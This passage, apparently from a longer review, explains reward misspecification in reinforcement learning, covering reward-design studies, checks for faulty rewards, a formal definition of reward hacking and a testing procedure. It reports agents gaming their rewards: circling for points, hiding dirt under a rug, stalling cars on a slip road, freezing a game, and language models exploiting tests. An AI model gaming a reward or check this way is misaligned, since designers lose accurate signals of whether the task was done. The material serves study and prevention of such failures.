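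Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on what the designers want. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses Atari to compare learning algorithms may not care how an agent gets its points, and can even see a clever exploit as a good sign. The same behaviour is useless to anyone who wants the boat to race.

These sources contain no similar list for agents rewarded only for results. Rewarding only the result does prevent one kind of distortion, because an agent can't win several times in one game as it can repeatedly collect targets in a lagoon. But the agent can still pause the game, make its opponent crash or exploit a fault in the physics. The small number of known exploits may also make sparse rewards look safer than they are. An agent that never reaches a reward can't learn to exploit it, and a designer who sees it wander aimlessly will report that it failed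 to learn, not that it cheated. Krakovna and colleagues expect stronger algorithms to find intricate loopholes that weaker ones miss, and that applies to a faulty test for winning as much as to a faulty score.

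## How designers test whether a reward distorts behaviour

Supporters of hand-designed rewards accept some risk of distortion because they expect to notice and correct it. GT Sophy's designers found loopholes in their collision penalties before the first public races. But in a study of expert designers, more than half submitted a faulty reward for a very small game. Even a reward that passes its tests may fail with another learning algorithm or a more capable agent.

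### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people, ranging from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, design rewards this way. Each participant had an hour to train an agent for a game called Hungry Thirsty.

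The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step, the agent can move, eat or drink, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty, and it is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The first 12 struggled with a 6 by 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 by 4 grid.

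The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true objective. It did for 83 per cent of the rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
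| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

These rewards can leave the agent with no reason to seek food, even though it earns more for each need it satisfies. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.5 per step. In the 4 by 4 grid, the food can be nine steps away. If the agent walks there, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty, it earns about 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 14 in 28 steps, which is also 0.5 per step. On 61 per cent of these trips, it would become thirsty before reaching the food. When the food is three steps away, the same kind of trip earns about 0.7 per step, so it is worth making.

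The same participant had said during the session that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty could keep it at the water. Booth and colleagues found that only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up, while 83 per cent ranked the four situations by how good each one was and set the rewards accordingly. Nearly all (97 per cent) shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the true objective alone.

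### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried. They scored each combination of algorithm and reward by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger over 5,000 training episodes. The ranking of the rewards differed greatly between algorithms. The correlation between any two rankings was between −0.08 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

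One reward averaged 232,055 with Double DQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had chosen it because the difference was extreme. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, but it was still far too large to be chance. Changing a setting, such as the discount factor, could have a similar effect. With a simple Q-learning agent, another reward did about seven times as well at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

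For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Designers who assume they need shaping may therefore spend time making the reward worse.

The researchers call a reward overfitted if it works well in the conditions where its designer tuned it but poorly in others. They checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68 per cent), an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is easy to fail, because the better result may come from an algorithm the participant never used. The computer experiments are stronger evidence that a reward's success depends on the learner.

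Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. Designers can then tune the second version without changing the first.

### Checking a reward on paper

Designers can find some faults without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks:

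| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to act, with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy |
| Preferences | Two episodes that people and the reward rank in opposite orders |
| Risk | A willingness to gamble that people would not share |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns or costs nothing |
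| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until agents did well |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or rule for ending episodes |

Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. Nine rewards gave enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of them scored the crash higher. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would be acceptable, by the researchers' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Its designers had noticed a different fault. The reward kept the car in the centre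 of the track, so it didn't take the best line.

Suppose a racing game gives 1 point for each of 20 checkpoints, 10 for finishing and another 5 for winning. A crash subtracts 5 and ends the race. To check whether the reward matches their preferences, designers can compare a car that crashes after 18 checkpoints with one that drives cleanly but passes only 12 before time runs out. Without discounting, the first scores 18 − 5 = 13 and the second scores 12. If the designers prefer the clean driver, the reward ranks the two cars in the wrong order.

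The risk check compares a safe choice with a gamble. A car in second place can stay there and finish with 30, or try to overtake. If it succeeds, it wins and earns 35. If it fails, it crashes after ten checkpoints and earns 5. The two choices are equally good when the chance of success p satisfies

30 = 35p + 5(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.83. The agent should therefore attempt any pass that fails less than one time in six. If the designers would tolerate only one crash in 20 attempts, they need a penalty of 75 instead of 5. A penalty that large might stop an untrained agent from racing at all, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its full value as the agent improves.

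These checks are harder to apply when nobody knows which behaviours to compare. OpenAI's researchers could have found the fault in the CoastRunners reward by comparing the score for finishing a race with the score for three minutes of circling, but they would first have had to imagine the circling. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't practically check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving.

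Software can count how often a reward ranks episodes the same way people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposed a score for this that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If an expert compares 15 pairs of episodes and the reward ranks 12 of them the same way, with no ties, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. In a study with 11 practitioners, the score helped them choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty.

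In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of clips, but only six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so it didn't save much work.

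### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea of comparing preferences into a formal test. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under two rewards, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Take three policies in a boat race, with invented values:

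| Policy | True objective | Points | Reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Finish last | 0.5 | 50 | 1 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 67 | 0 |

Points and the true objective are a hackable pair because switching from winning to circling raises points from 60 to 67 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0. The reward for finishing passes the test on these three policies because it never reverses the order in which the true objective ranks any two of them, although it is the same for winning and coming last.

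Adding a reckless policy that wins 60 per cent of races and sinks in the rest makes the pair hackable. This policy's true return and expected reward for finishing are both 0.6. Switching from it to always finishing last raises the reward to 1 but lowers the true return to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

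When designers test a finite set of policies, a useful proxy can pass without matching the true objective exactly, as the reward for finishing did at first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the original theorem about such sets. Under the corrected condition, if each policy's visits to states and actions are written as a list of numbers and treated as a point, the points must not all lie on one line.

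Potential-based shaping passes the test because it subtracts the same amount, the potential of the starting state, from every policy's return. If that potential is 10, the true returns in the table become −9, −9.5 and −10, in the same order as before. The reckless policy's return becomes −9.4, which is still between the returns for winning and coming last. Designers should compare recorded episodes that begin in the same state, because differences in the starting potential can change which episode has the higher return.

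A hackable reward may still be safe to use. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of an unhackable reward "arguably too strict", partly because it includes policies that are good but earn a low proxy reward, which an agent would be unlikely to find. Nearly every proxy fails this test, so designers have to learn which ones will cause trouble from the agents they train.

### More capable agents

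Agents that behave well in early tests can behave worse as they become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID response, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

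Five of the nine rewards led to policies with low true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. For example, agents controlled cars joining a motorway, and the designers wanted to shorten journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that other traffic could keep moving. If 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second while one waits, the average speed is 23.75 metres per second. That is higher than if all 20 cars slowed to 20 metres per second to let each other in, but the waiting car never arrives.

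In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues wanted the agent to survive while flying smoothly, but gave it too small a penalty for jerky movement. Both the training reward and the true reward rose at first, but the true reward fell with more training.

A second reward for Riverraid encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the researchers used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks did better on both rewards, flying more skilfully and earning points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they survived without flying anywhere. The researchers counted neither Riverraid reward among the five failures.

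Checking how well a proxy reward correlates with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues tested, the two were positively correlated across episodes, often strongly, even when agents exploited the proxy. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

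Later studies of language models don't repeat these experiments, and their results are mixed on whether more capable models exploit rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models tended to have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. More capable models may be better both at understanding the intended task and at finding exploits, so the effect of capability probably depends on how hard the task is to understand and how hard the exploits are to find.

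The shift to exploiting a reward may be easier to predict than Pan and colleagues feared. *SimHack* (2026) used earlier training runs to predict when language models would begin to do this, and its predictions captured how the timing changed with model size and learning rate. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for agents learning games from scratch.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In a small experiment from October 2026, Osei tried to isolate the cause of a distortion and then repair it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a DQN agent trained on a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent could vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true objective was to put dirt in the bin, but the proxy reward counted the squares that a cheap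 sensor didn't detect as dirty. Covering a patch and vacuuming it up therefore both earned 1, and emptying the vacuum earned nothing.

The agent rarely found any reward by chance, so Osei added potential-based shaping that guided it towards the dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. Such shaping doesn't change which policy is best if it is implemented correctly, so the proxy probably caused any cheating.

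The repair subtracted 2 whenever the agent covered dirt, or still had some in its vacuum when the episode ended. Covering a patch therefore earned 1 − 2 = −1. Osei also showed the repaired agent 20 episodes of honest cleaning and trained it for longer. The final policies did the following in a 40-step test:

| | Proxy and shaping only | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
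| Patches put in the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Patches picked up but not delivered | 0 | 1 |
| Patches left alone | 2 | 1 |

Osei concludes that the repaired agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt, but the reported cost of 1 means that it abandoned one patch.

In this game, the rise in the proxy always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number covered or abandoned. For the repaired agent, the proxy rose by 3, with 2 patches delivered and 1 covered or abandoned. If the designers stopped an episode before the agent could cover or abandon more than K patches, the number delivered would be at least the rise in the proxy minus K. Osei proved this but didn't train an agent with such a limit.

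The study used a single layout, and the demonstrations or the extra training may account for some of the improvement. The repair also required Osei to know both exploits in advance, so it is a good way to fix exploits that designers have already found, but it doesn't reveal new ones.

### A testing procedure

Designers can combine these methods in four steps:

1. **Log the true objective separately.** Record wins, finished races or another direct measure of success next to the training reward, before any wrapper changes it. Look for points where the reward keeps rising but success doesn't. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models began to cheat as their true reward levelled off or fell.
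2. **Watch whole episodes throughout training.** Include the episodes with the highest reward, since a bug like the one in Riverraid may appear in only some of them. Keep watching after the first good results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models often played several games of Wordle before they found a planted exploit, and then almost always used it again.
3. **Remove one reward term at a time and retrain.** Compare the agents by the true objective, with several training runs for each version. In Pokémon Red, this revealed that the healing reward caused the endless fights, but also that agents rarely healed without it.
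4. **Retrain with another algorithm.** If success collapses, the reward may suit only the first learner. If the new agent earns more reward but succeeds less often, it has probably found a fault that the first one missed. Before relying on the reward for a larger network or a longer run, repeat the first two steps at that scale.
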